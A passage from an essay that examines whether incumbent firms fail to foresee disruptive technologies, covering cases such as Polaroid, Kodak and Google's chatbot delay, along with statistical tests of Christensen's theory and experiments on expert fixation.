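### Polaroid

Polaroid, the leader in instant photography, offers better support than Seagate for the idea that executives' beliefs are what harms incumbent firms. Tripsas and Gavetti (2000), in *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, studied Polaroid's response to digital imaging because they thought earlier research had paid too little attention to how managers think.

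Polaroid began working on digital imaging early and spent heavily on it. According to Davies's *Polaroid*, a set of MIT lecture notes on a study of the company, it set up a digital imaging group in 1981 and a microelectronics laboratory in 1986. By 1989 more than 40 percent of its research and development budget went to digital imaging. According to The National, Polaroid was "more than alert" to advances in electronic imaging and worked throughout the 1980s on assumptions about electronic cameras for consumers. It had a prototype of a digital camera, the PDC-2000, by 1992 but did not announce the camera until March 1996, at a price between $3,000 and $5,000. Digitalkameramuseum's *Polaroid PDC-2000* attributes the delay partly to management.

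Polaroid's executives had drawn two lessons from the company's history that no longer applied. They believed that long-term research produced great products and that great products created their own markets, so they saw little value in market research. The SX-70, an instant camera that took eight and a half years and $500 million to develop, had seemed to confirm this in 1972. They also believed that a photography company makes its money on film. Davies quotes a description of the plan as "the razor/blade", after the practice of selling razors cheaply and earning the profit on blades. Patents had protected Polaroid's film so well that Kodak, which began selling instant cameras in 1976, had to leave the market and later paid $925 million in damages.

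Polaroid's executives preferred projects in which customers would keep buying supplies, because a digital camera sells without any film. These projects included a digital camera with a built-in instant printer and Helios, a system for printing medical images on Polaroid's own film. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Polaroid showed Helios as a work in progress in 1989 and shipped the first version in 1993, and that the delay may have raised its costs. In 1997 more than 90 percent of Polaroid's revenue still came from established products, and digital imaging had lost between $120 million and $130 million. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2001.

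Polaroid's case fits Prahalad and Bettis's idea of dominant logic better than Seagate's decision does, because the preference for film came from inside the company rather than from its customers. The pattern of Polaroid's projects also fits the remarks Davies quotes. But the technical experts did not misjudge the technology. The camera existed, and the executives' doubts were about how to earn a profit on it.

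Those doubts also had some basis, because many companies could make digital cameras and none had a monopoly like Polaroid's. Tripsas and Gavetti's case cannot show what would have happened if Polaroid had sold its camera in 1992. The closest evidence comes from Kodak, which did sell digital cameras in large numbers.

### Kodak

Steve Sasson, an electrical engineer in a Kodak research laboratory, completed the first portable digital camera in 1975 and presented it to senior managers several times. Kodak patented the camera but did not sell it. Vinokurova and Kapoor (2022), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, attribute this to the pictures' low resolution, the camera's high cost, and managers' doubts that customers wanted to look at photographs on a television screen. These objections were sensible in 1975, so the familiar story that complacent managers hid the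 camera to protect the company's film business is only partly true.

Vinokurova and Kapoor studied Kodak's annual reports, financial filings, speeches, organization charts, employee newspaper and technical reports, and interviewed 27 people involved in the decisions. They found that Kodak had expected film to become obsolete. In 1956 it designed a satellite camera system that sent images to Earth by radio instead of returning film. In 1972 it created a division to buy companies with promising new imaging technologies. A 1978 forecast was that digital photography would replace film in the 2000s, which is roughly what happened.

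A second forecast followed in 1981, when Sony announced an electronic camera and Vincent Barabba, Kodak's head of market intelligence, led a study of the threat. Chunka Mui's *How Kodak Failed* (*Forbes*, 2012) reports that the study found digital photography could replace film and that Kodak had about ten years to prepare. That estimate was, if anything, too short, since the consumer market for digital cameras did not take off until the late 1990s.

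Kodak's managers did hesitate in the 1970s. In 1976 the company introduced a copier, its first product based on digital technology, which was so good that David Kearns, later the head of Xerox, compared it to an atomic bomb. But copier companies leased expensive machines directly to customers and charged by the copy, while Kodak was used to selling through dealers, and its managers never built the national sales and service organization they needed to challenge Xerox. Vinokurova and Kapoor accept this as a case of managers too attached to an old way of doing business. There was already unease in the 1950s, when the founding director of Kodak's laboratories told colleagues working on photocopying that he found it interesting but hated to see them do it, because it would help others displace film.

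From the 1980s on, hesitation explains much less of Kodak's failure. The company set up separate units for digital technology, funded startups, bought other companies and sold dozens of digital products. Its engineers designed Apple's first digital camera, the QuickTake 100, and one of its scientists helped found the group behind the JPEG format for digital images. It spent about the same share of its sales on research as Fujifilm, its main rival in film, which survived. Kodak hired two chief executives from outside who had run digital businesses, and in the mid-1990s its managers looked for a buyer for the whole company. It had the largest share of the digital camera market in the mid-2000s but went bankrupt in 2012.

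Kodak's outside chief executives helped less than one would expect if insiders' attachment to film had been the main problem. Vinokurova and Kapoor's explanation is that Kodak's leaders measured digital projects against the profits from film, which hardly anything could match. Nobody knew which digital products would succeed or when customers would switch. The film business kept growing through most of the 1990s and remained very profitable, while the digital projects disappointed. Each new leader tried a different strategy, which cost a great deal and left employees unsure where the company was going.

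On this account, a correct forecast may have been of limited use. Kodak could know in 1978 that film would last another twenty-odd years without knowing which business to enter instead, and moving early meant spending money for years on products that few people wanted. Perhaps no decision could have kept Kodak at its old size. Phones later took over most of the market for simple cameras, so even the lead in digital cameras would have been temporary.

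The people interviewed had worked at Kodak for an average of 24 years and had reason to remember themselves as farsighted. Letters to shareholders were written at the time, but executives write them partly to reassure investors, so praise for a digital product in a letter doesn't prove that the executives cared much about it. Kodak's spending, patents and products are stronger evidence, and they are enough to show that the company saw digital photography coming.

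### Google and OpenAI

Google researchers invented the transformer, the neural network design that ChatGPT uses. It relates all the words in a passage to one another at once. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues published it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), and in 2018 OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory, used the design to build its first GPT model.

Google also had a chatbot, Meena, which its researchers announced in January 2020. The company did not release it, citing concerns about safety and bias. A successor, LaMDA, followed in May 2021. Two of the engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to let the public use the technology. Miles Kruppa and Sam Schechner reported in *The Wall Street Journal* in 2023 that executives turned them down because the chatbot did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. De Freitas and Shazeer left and founded their own chatbot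 company.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within weeks, Google's management had declared a "code red", according to *The New York Times*. CNBC reported that employees at a staff meeting that December asked whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, replied that wrong answers would harm Google's reputation more than a startup's, so Google had to be more careful.

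Arrow's replacement effect could also explain the delay. Alphabet, Google's parent company, took in about $162 billion from search and related advertising in 2022, and a chatbot that answers a question directly gives users less reason to click on an advertisement. OpenAI had no such business to protect. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of Google's caution came from worry about the product and how much from worry about revenue, because both were reasons to wait.

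The worry about the product was at least well founded, because chatbots do make things up. In February 2023 Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, with an advertisement in which Bard made a false claim about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google's staff, unlike those at the other three companies, had noticed a hazard in the new product as well as an opportunity. OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, first, with the same kind of flaw. Its employees told *MIT Technology Review* in 2023 that they had thought of ChatGPT as a research preview and that its popularity had surprised them too.

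Google then caught up. It merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released the first of its Gemini models that December. Two years later, after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red". As of late 2026, neither company has beaten the other. In November the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, behind a model from Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded. Google's Gemini 4 is also among the strongest public models.

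In early 2023, an author could have used Google as a textbook example of an incumbent that failed to see a threat. The same facts about Meena and LaMDA now also fit an account of a large company that waited, lost some ground and recovered.

### Carriage makers and the choice of cases

Carriage makers are an older example. Blank writes in *Blind to Disruption* that the United States had more than 4,000 carriage and wagon makers in the early twentieth century, and that only one, Studebaker, went on to make cars. Studebaker sold electric cars from 1902 and gasoline cars from 1904, and stayed in the business until 1966. Blank blames the other companies' failure to switch on executives who could not imagine a world different from the one they had mastered.

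Blank's own list of causes doesn't fit that explanation very well. Cars required engines, steel and electrical systems, which carriage builders did not know how to make, and most of their firms were too small to pay for new factories. Blank later writes that the real problem is a lack of incentive to act on the future, not an inability to see it. His count of survivors also varies from one to three. One of the extra two, Fisher Body, made car bodies, and its founders had worked for a carriage firm. The other, Durant-Dort, never built a car, but its co-founder William Durant, who knew the carriage industry thoroughly, saw the car industry's potential early and used his carriage fortune to set up General Motors in 1908.

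Even an exact count of failures would not show how many of these firms did not foresee the threat from cars. The owner of a small wagon shop may have understood what cars would do to the trade, kept selling wagons while farmers still bought them, and then closed.

The more general problem is what researchers call selection on the outcome, meaning that writers choose most of these cases because the company failed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 incumbents meet a new technology. Executives at 100 of them dismiss it, those at the other 100 take it seriously, and ten companies in each group fail. An author who studies the 20 failures will find ten with dismissive executives and probably some embarrassing memos. The author would have to study the 180 survivors too to see that dismissing the technology made no difference.

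A single dated document in a company's history can still refute a general claim. The 1978 forecast refutes the claim that Kodak was taken by surprise, and Seagate's prototypes show that a company can lose its lead even when its engineers are fully informed.

Hindsight also affects which documents a historian notices. A company with Kodak's research budget must have produced many forecasts, and the one from 1978 stands out because it came true. Its existence doesn't prove that the chief executive believed it, or that it was more persuasive at the time than forecasts that film would last. To judge how well Kodak's insiders predicted the future, a historian would need all the forecasts that reached its managers, including the ones that turned out to be wrong.

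## Statistical tests of the disruption pattern

Company histories can't show how often entrants overtake incumbents, so several researchers have studied many cases using the same questions. They found that the full pattern Christensen described is uncommon, and that incumbents have launched important new technologies about as often as entrants have. Most of these researchers counted products and market shares and did not measure what managers expected, so their results are better evidence of which firms won than of which firms foresaw the change.

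### Seventy-seven cases put to industry experts

When statistical tests failed to support his theory, Christensen replied that their measures were too blunt and that detailed case histories would confirm it. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested this claim in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They collected the 77 examples of disruption in *The Innovator's Dilemma* and its sequel, *The Innovator's Solution*, which Christensen wrote with Raynor, then surveyed and interviewed 79 experts on those industries. In *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation* (2017), King gives the number of experts as 82 and reports that 58 percent were academics, 18 percent had written book-length histories, 10 percent were financial analysts, and 14 percent had taken part in the industries.

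The interviewers did not mention disruption until the end of each conversation, to avoid leading the experts. They first asked about four things that should be true if the theory fits the case.

| Element of the theory | Present | Absent | A case where it was absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbents were steadily improving their product | 53 | 24 | Local butchers, before the large meatpackers |
| The improvements went beyond what customers could use ("overshoot") | 17 | 60 | Hand-drawn animation, before computer animation |
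| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 | 30 | Postal services facing email |
| Incumbents floundered | 48 | 29 | Business lenders, whose work credit scoring supported |

Only seven cases (9 percent) had all four elements. Amazon, Salesforce and Intuit's QuickBooks were among the best fits. The coding rules favored the theory, because King and Baatartogtokh counted an element as present whenever experts on a case disagreed about it. The sample also favored the theory, because Christensen and Raynor had picked these cases to illustrate it.

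The figure of seven depends heavily on overshoot, which only 17 cases had, so no more than 17 could have had all four elements. The survey question was whether products were improving faster than "most customers" could absorb. This is a stricter condition than the theory needs, since a disruptive entrant can start at the low end or in a new market. An expert could therefore truthfully answer no about a case that fits Christensen's account. Some experts also found the idea hard to apply, including a doctor who wondered whether overshoot in surgery would mean "too little risk of death".

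Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, made a related objection in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He considered overshoot a side issue, since a firm can serve its customers perfectly and still get into trouble. He also argued that the first element only identifies the cases to which the theory applies, so the 24 cases without it should not count against the theory. But he thought "floundered" was too weak a word for the devastating blow Christensen had in mind. Baatartogtokh replied that Christensen and Raynor discuss overshoot at length and treat it as the disrupter's opportunity. He added that a diversified company can be badly hurt in one market and survive in others.

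The magazine also published replies by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, the lawyer Martin Bienenstock, and Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere complained that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries and that the theory has more than four elements. Bienenstock called the percentage of cases with all four elements meaningless. He argued that Christensen had set out to identify which inferior products were likely to take a leader's market, and had never promised to explain every decline.

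Gans and Bienenstock are right that seven out of 77 is a poor summary. The 29 cases in which incumbents did not flounder count more heavily against Christensen, who had claimed that disrupters displace the leaders "nearly every time". Applying Gans's stricter definition of failure to the same cases could only raise the number of incumbents that did not fail.

The survey had no question about whether managers had foreseen the change. An accurate forecast would have done little to help incumbents in the 30 cases where they could not respond. American law schools, for example, would have lost their accreditation if they had taught too many hours online, and regulation kept airlines from competing on price until 1978. Companies that knew about forestry and sawmills had no particular ability to make plastics.

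In the interviews, some experts described managers who misjudged a rival. The clearest example of experience misleading people is boxed beef, which arrives at the shop already cut and packed. The meatpackers Swift and Armour dismissed it because the meat was frozen and their own attempts to sell frozen beef had failed. An industry historian said they later "slapped their foreheads". Other experts doubted that this was typical. One, who had studied disk drives, said managers make the right choices on average, since companies with the necessary skills tend to adopt the new technology and weaker ones earn what they can from the old business while it lasts. An airline expert said the obstacle in that industry was structural, not cognitive, because a low-cost airline needed different planes, workers, airports and gates.

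Most of the experts King and Baatartogtokh consulted were scholars looking back on an industry, with no business to defend. People who cite the theory to argue that experts are blind mean managers looking ahead, so using these scholars to test it is less odd than it may seem. There were about as many experts as cases, which is a bigger problem because many of the verdicts probably rest on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh argue correctly that a few random errors would not change their main findings, but an error that most experts share could. For example, people who know an industry's history in detail may find any simple account of it incomplete.

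King and Baatartogtokh also offer explanations of entrants' success that do not depend on incumbents failing to see what was coming. Steel companies had agreed to expensive pensions and health care while trade laws protected them from imports, and could not afford these benefits once the protection ended. In at least 30 percent of the cases, a new opportunity such as the internet set off a rush in which entrants outnumbered incumbents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five incumbents and 95 startups each try a different way of selling online, and that each has the same chance of finding the best one. A startup will win 95 percent of the time, even if the incumbents saw the opportunity just as clearly.

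### Predictions made in advance

A prediction tests a theory more fairly than an old case does, because hindsight cannot influence it. In their 1995 article, Bower and Christensen wrote that disk drive companies were ignoring the new 1.8-inch drives in a way that was "eerily familiar". They suggested that new competitors would displace companies that stayed with the 2.5-inch format. Gary Marks, the vice president for disk drive marketing at Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, and Bower and Christensen replied that he was making "exactly the mistake we warn against". By 2015, according to King and Baatartogtokh, 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch drives dominated the industry and nobody still made 1.8-inch drives.

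Conner had dominated the market for 2.5-inch drives, so Marks was the kind of insider the theory would give us reason to distrust. His forecast was right, but one correct forecast is weak evidence of foresight.

Christensen and Raynor also wrongly predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would disrupt X-ray imaging. Instead, better X-ray scanners and then magnetic resonance imaging left ultrasound with specialized uses such as prenatal care. These examples come from critics, who had reason to look for failures. To measure the theory's accuracy, someone would have to score all of its authors' predictions, including the ones that came true.

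At least one startup seems to have suffered from relying on incumbents to overlook its product. Its managers hoped that the big camera companies would ignore their idea for a "disruptive" camera as thin as a credit card. An established competitor noticed it, launched a better one and drove the startup out of the market. The story comes from a teaching case that Christensen co-wrote.

### Counting new technologies

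Researchers can also start from a list of new products and identify who introduced each one. *The Incumbent's Curse* (Chandy and Tellis, 2000) did this for consumer durables and office products. Chandy and Tellis chose 49 product categories with sales of more than a million units in 1994 and looked for the most important innovations in each since 1850. Three experts rated the innovations on how much the technology had changed and how much more the product offered customers. Of the 64 innovations with reliable records, 53 qualified as radical. Chandy and Tellis counted a firm as an incumbent if it was selling the previous generation of product when the new one appeared.

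Incumbents introduced 47 percent of the radical innovations and other firms introduced 53 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. But other firms introduced 22 of the 30 innovations (73 percent) from before the Second World War, while incumbents introduced 17 of the 23 (74 percent) from after it. With so few postwar cases, the incumbents' lead is suggestive rather than certain. If both kinds of firm were equally likely to come first, a split at least as uneven as 17 to 6 would occur about 3.5 percent of the time.

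An even split would be a good result for incumbents, because any industry has far more firms outside it than inside. Firms with at least 2,500 employees introduced 42 percent of the radical innovations but never made up more than 0.25 percent of American manufacturers. However, this comparison exaggerates the advantage of size and experience, because most outside firms never try to enter a given industry. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How to Succeed with Radical Innovation*, more recent research by J.P. Eggers and Aseem Kaul found that incumbents are more likely than smaller firms to pursue new technological opportunities, and more likely to succeed.

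Chandy and Tellis suggest that large companies became more innovative after the war because they split themselves into divisions that competed with one another. Hattori-Seiko, a leading maker of mechanical watches, developed the first quartz watch this way. It had two divisions with separate laboratories and factories, chose between their prototypes, and launched the watch in 1969. A dominant Swiss watchmaker, the Société Suisse pour l'Industrie Horlogère, did not sell quartz watches until much later and lost much of its market position.

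Chandy and Tellis recorded only the first firm to sell each innovation, so they counted the quartz watch as a success for incumbents, even though a major incumbent was late. Their figures contradict the idea that experience in an industry generally prevents a firm from seeing or making the next product, but they do not show how many of the other incumbents were taken by surprise.

In *Demystifying Disruption*, Sood and Tellis (2011) tested Christensen's claims about inferior new technologies more directly. They tracked all 36 technologies that firms had ever sold in seven markets: lighting, data transfer, computer memory, printers, monitors, music recording and painkillers. They counted a new technology as a "lower attack" if it entered the market performing worse than the best existing one on the main measure, such as storage capacity for computer memory. Incumbents introduced lower-attack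 technologies as often as entrants did.

In a 2010 working paper, Sood and Tellis counted a "firm disruption" when a company using the new technology gained a larger market share than the biggest company using the leading technology. New technologies led to a firm disruption in 8 of 36 cases (22 percent). Entrants with initially inferior technologies, the disruptors in Christensen's theory, caused two of the eight. In a statistical model of the risk over time, a technology was less likely to cause disruption if an entrant had introduced it. The model uses 1,942 years of data, summed across technologies, but this estimate is fragile because it rests on only eight firm disruptions and the model includes several variables.

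The definitions are a larger problem. Sood and Tellis define a technology by its scientific principle, so all the disk drives that Christensen studied, from 14 inches down, count as one technology, magnetic storage. Their data therefore omit the shifts between drive sizes that inspired his theory. They also count any firm already in the market as an incumbent, even if its share is tiny. If a minor incumbent uses a new technology to overtake the leader, the disruption is attributed to an incumbent, even though the leader may not have foreseen it.

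The 28 technologies that caused no firm disruption are just as hard to interpret. Some may have failed to improve. For others, the leading firm may have recognized the technology early and kept its lead by adopting it, which would be evidence of foresight. Researchers still do not agree on how to define disruptive innovation, and Konno (2026) proposes a new definition after examining 149 documents on the subject.

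### Measuring the motive to wait

Igami tried to measure why incumbents were slow to innovate, using the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch disk drives between 1981 and 1998. In the version of his paper published in 2017, he attributes at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents' and entrants' innovation to cannibalization, a higher figure than in his 2011 draft.

Besides cannibalization and preemption, Igami's model includes a third force, the difference in innovation costs between incumbents and entrants, which could favor either group. Nobody can observe these forces directly, so he inferred them in stages from 23 volumes of an annual industry publication, the *DISK/TREND Reports*. He first estimated how readily buyers of desktop computers would accept one size of drive in place of the other, which determines how many of its own sales a firm would lose by offering both. He then used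 this result and an estimate of production costs to calculate the profit a firm could expect against any number of competitors.

Igami then looked at what each firm did every year. An incumbent could leave the industry, keep making only the old drive or add the new one, and a potential entrant could enter or stay out. He calculated what the one-time cost of innovating must have been for these choices to make sense. To measure each force, he simulated the industry again with firms that ignored it, and compared the result with the original simulation.

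Innovating cost incumbents substantially less than it cost entrants. One would expect it to cost incumbents more if outdated skills or rigid procedures had been their main obstacle. Igami suggests that cannibalization may explain much of what other researchers had attributed to organizational inertia.

His model cannot test whether incumbents foresaw the change, however, because it assumes that every firm correctly anticipates how the industry is likely to develop. If incumbents had overlooked the small drive, their delay would have appeared in the estimates as something else, most likely a high cost of innovating. The estimated cost was low, which is mild evidence that oversight was not the main cause of the delay. The model also covers only desktop computers, where the two sizes competed, and leaves out the portable computers whose growth Seagate's executives failed to predict.

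### Whether entrants are outsiders

None of these studies shows that the people who ran the entrants knew less about the industry than the people who ran the incumbents. The evidence indicates that new firms are not usually the first to sell a new kind of product, and that founders without experience do not do best. If ignorance of the old business were an advantage, we would expect the opposite in both cases.

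In *Swift and Smart*, Franco, Sarkar and colleagues (2009) compiled a census of disk drive makers from 1977 to 1997, when five new drive sizes appeared. They counted a firm as a pioneer if it sold a new size within a year of that size's introduction. Entrants pioneered a size 11 times and incumbents 10 times. In Christensen's account, entrants nearly always came first. These results look different partly because an incumbent that followed ten months later would still count as a pioneer. Incumbents entered a new size after the first year 92 times and stayed out 120 times.

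Franco and colleagues found that technically strong firms that pioneered a new market were more likely to survive than firms that never left their original market, while technically weak pioneers were less likely to. They measured technical skill by how much data a firm's drives held per square inch, compared with the best drives of the same size. They estimated that pioneering began to help when a firm's drives reached about a third of the best density available.

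Many entrants were also founded by insiders. *Knowledge Transfer Through Inheritance* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2004) studied "spin-outs" in the disk drive industry, companies started by former employees of incumbents. It found that the more capable the parent company was when the founders left, the more capable the new company became. An earlier working paper, *Knowledge Transfer through Congenital Learning* (Agarwal, Echambadi and colleagues, 2002), reported that this inheritance made spin-outs more likely to survive than other entrants.

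Parent companies that were strong in both technology and opening new markets produced fewer spin-outs than companies that were strong in only one. A likely reason is that engineers leave when their employer has a promising technology and won't sell it, as De Freitas and Shazeer did at Google. In such cases, someone inside the incumbent saw the opportunity but failed to persuade the people in charge. Argyres and Mostafa describe a similar inheritance of knowledge from parent companies in the early American car industry, where spin-offs such as Ford and Chevrolet were important.

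The pattern extends well beyond disk drives and cars. In *Age and High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (2020), Pierre Azoulay, Benjamin Jones, Daniel Kim and Javier Miranda used American administrative records to study company founders. The founders of the fastest-growing one in a thousand new companies were, on average, 45 when they started them. Founders with previous experience in the same industry were much more likely to succeed than those without it. A company can grow fast without overthrowing an incumbent, and experienced people may start companies only when they have an unusually good idea. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the belief that newcomers succeed because they don't know how things are done.

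Established companies with younger managers tend to produce more radical innovations. In *Radical and Incremental Innovation*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Celik (2022) found that this is mostly because firms that are more "open to disruption" both produce more radical innovations and hire younger managers. Once they accounted for that hiring tendency, a manager's age had a small effect.

When people leave an incumbent and successfully build the new product elsewhere, their knowledge of the industry was probably not what held their old employer back. The comparison is imperfect because those who leave may be more flexible than colleagues with the same training who stay. For those who stay, company data can't separate the effect of their experience from that of their position.

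## Experiments and studies on expertise and flexibility

Unlike company data, experiments on individuals can separate the effect of experience from the effect of position. They show that a familiar method can keep even strong experts from noticing a better one. But in chess, where psychologists have measured this most precisely, the strongest experts are the least affected.

### Water jars

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which people worked out how to measure a set amount of water with three unmarked jars, A, B and C. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solution is to fill B, then pour from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100. Luchins gave his subjects several problems that they could solve by this rule, B − A − 2C.

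He then gave them a problem with a shortcut. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the rule still works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but it is easier to fill A and pour off C (23 − 3 = 20). More than 80 percent of the trained subjects missed the shortcut. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect (from a German word for a mental set), in which fixation on a familiar method keeps a person from finding a better one.

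Using the long rule is not necessarily a mistake. Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, pointed out that someone who knows the rule can apply it in a few seconds and might lose time looking for a shortcut. A better test is a problem that the rule can't solve. For example, with jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, only A − C works. According to Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008), 64 percent of trained subjects failed a problem of this type, compared with 5 percent of people who had skipped the practice problems.

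More practice makes the effect stronger. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with “Set” Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems. Of the students with no practice, 76 percent used the shortcut on both of the next two problems, compared with 22 percent after one practice problem and 7 percent after 40. On the problem that only the short method could solve, everyone who had done five or ten practice problems succeeded, but only 43 percent of those who had done 40 did. Each group had about 14 students, so the percentages are rough. Some psychologists had predicted that flexibility would return once the rule became automatic and left people free to think about the task. Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of this with up to 40 practice problems.

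The fixation was also fairly easy to reduce. None of the students given ten practice problems used the shortcut on both problems before they met one that the rule could not solve, but 60 percent did afterward. When Luchins warned his trained subjects not to be blind, more than half switched to the short method. Vallée-Tourangeau, Euden and Hearn, in *Einstellung defused*, found less fixation when people handled real jars at a sink, although Shulman reports that Luchins had little success with real jars. People seem to keep using an old method mainly when they have no sign that it is no longer the best one.

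The water jar experiments are good evidence that experience can make people do worse than beginners. But solving 40 problems by the same method in one sitting doesn't make a student an expert, and most professions involve more than one rule.

### Experts at neighboring tasks

Several studies seem to show that expertise can hinder people on some tasks. In 1989, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge players compete against a computer under changed rules. Deep changes to the game's structure disrupted the experts more than the novices, though the experts still played better. In 1995, Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt asked people to judge the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. Waitresses and bartenders were less accurate than people who had served fewer drinks. In 1998, Jennifer Wiley asked people to find a word that connects several others. Those who knew a lot about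 baseball did worse when the words suggested an incorrect baseball term.

Bilalić and colleagues object that none of these studies tested experts on what they were expert in. Changing the rules of bridge creates a different game, and knowing baseball does not make someone an expert at word puzzles. Their objection is reasonable if the question is whether experts are rigid in their own work. But someone who asks a specialist about a new risk may be asking about a neighboring subject without realizing it. If so, the bartenders are a closer comparison than experts working on familiar problems.

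### Chess players

Psychologists can test chess experts within their own field, and ratings measure each player's skill. Bilalić and colleagues showed strong players a position that White could win in two ways. One was the "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that coaches teach to all young players, in which White sacrifices the queen so that one of Black's own pieces blocks the king's escape. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. The players had unlimited time to find the shortest win.

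The stronger players all noticed the smothered mate first, then looked for a shorter win. Those who missed the three-move win saw the position again with one bishop moved, which made the smothered mate impossible. They all then found the three-move win, so they had been capable of finding it all along. The researchers gave weaker players only the changed position, to show how hard the three-move win was to find without a distraction.

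In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in more ordinary positions. The table shows how many players found the best solution in the three-move problem and in the four harder problems of the second experiment. Skill is measured in standard deviations above the average rated player.

| Players | Skill | Three-move win, familiar solution present | Three-move win, familiar solution removed | Four problems, familiar solution present | Four problems, familiar solution removed |
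|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | +5 | 50% | 100% | 92% (with Grandmasters) | 100% |
| Masters | +4 | 18% | 100% | 69% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | +3 | 0% | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Class A | +2 | not tested | 63% | not tested | 91% |
| Class B | +1 | not tested | 13% | not tested | 66% |
| Class C | average | not tested | 0% | not tested | 47% |

To measure the size of the effect, Bilalić and colleagues looked for weaker players who did as well without the distraction of a familiar solution as stronger players did with it. Masters found the short win 18 percent of the time when the familiar smothered mate was also available, close to the 13 percent for Class B players when it was not. Other skill levels matched similarly, so the familiar solution lowered the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, or 600 rating points. Under the standard rating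 formula, a player rated 600 points below an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(600/400)), or about 0.03 points per game.

The effect shrank as skill rose. In the first experiment, each additional 100 rating points multiplied the odds of finding the three-move win by 3.67, and all the Grandmasters found it. In the second experiment, each additional 100 points multiplied the odds of finding the best move by 1.82.

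One objection is that Grandmasters may know the rarer solutions so well that they never have to overcome the familiar one. In the second experiment, some of the best players saw the best move immediately. But on those problems, when players did not see it immediately, the top group still found it in 11 of 12 cases, compared with 13 of 24 for Masters and 11 of 32 for Candidate Masters.

In a third experiment, twelve chess players who specialized in one line of play saw a position with a feature that normally rules out a standard plan, but other changes to the position made the plan good again. Four of the five Grandmasters found the plan, and none of the other seven players did. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the best players are flexible because they know more, which would mean that flexibility does not require setting knowledge aside.

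Experts also underestimated the effect. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions to the first problem guessed that 74 percent of Masters and 59 percent of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but only 18 percent of Masters and no Candidate Masters did. An expert's confidence that any competent colleague would notice something is therefore poor evidence that colleagues have noticed it.

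The players who failed spent eight or nine seconds looking for a shorter win, about as long as those who found it, so they had not simply stopped trying. To learn why they failed, the same researchers used an infrared camera to record where Candidate Masters looked, and measured how much time they spent on the squares that mattered for each solution at successive stages of the search. One group had the position with both solutions, and the other had the position with only the short one.

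Chess players shown a position with both a familiar smothered mate and a shorter win said they were looking for a faster win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares of the smothered mate. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet explain that a familiar pattern directs attention to whatever fits it, and what the player then notices seems to confirm the pattern. The effect continued after the familiar solution was removed. Players who had seen both solutions then took 78 seconds to find the short win, while similar players who had not seen the earlier position took 37.

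In *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, Bilalić and McLeod (2014) report that they tracked the eyes of five players in the two-solution problem. All five failed to find the better solution, so the recordings could not show how a player gets past the first idea. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) recorded the eye movements of 17 expert and 17 novice chess-club players. In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best. Eight players in each group chose it. They kept looking at the part of the board relevant to that move throughout, and the experts among them were no better than the novices at looking away. The nine experts who chose the best move gradually shifted their attention elsewhere.

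The equal numbers suggest that expertise did not help players avoid the familiar move, which seems to conflict with the earlier results. But a test with one problem and 17 players in each group could easily miss a sizable difference. The experts also chose better moves overall.

### Cognitive entrenchment

Management scholar Erik Dane proposed a general explanation of expert rigidity in his 2010 paper *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*. He defines cognitive entrenchment as a high level of stability in a person's "domain schemas", which are organized sets of beliefs about what a field contains and how its parts affect one another. For instance, an engineer who has designed gasoline cars for decades may think of every car as built around an engine, and so ask the wrong questions about an electric one.

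Dane expects entrenchment to grow with expertise, but he describes two conditions that should weaken it. The first is a changing environment, where experts keep meeting cases that do not fit their schemas and have to revise those schemas. The second is attention to matters outside their field, which gives experts other ways to frame a problem. A specialist who does the same work every day and reads about nothing else should therefore be the most rigid.

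The water jar results fit the first condition, since 40 problems with one rule make for a nearly unchanging environment. Chess players meet new positions all the time, and the best of them were the least fixated. But none of these experiments tested the condition directly, which would require comparing equally skilled people in stable and changing environments. Dane's article is theoretical, and direct tests in workplaces have been scarce.

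The closest comparison comes from mathematics. Florenta Teodoridis, Michaël Bikard and Keyvan Vakili (2019) studied what happened when the collapse of the Soviet Union made a large body of Soviet mathematics available in the West. New knowledge suddenly arrived much faster in subfields where Soviet mathematicians had been strong than in those where they had been weak. Generalists had the advantage when a subfield changed slowly, but specialists did relatively better when change sped up, because they knew enough to use the new results.

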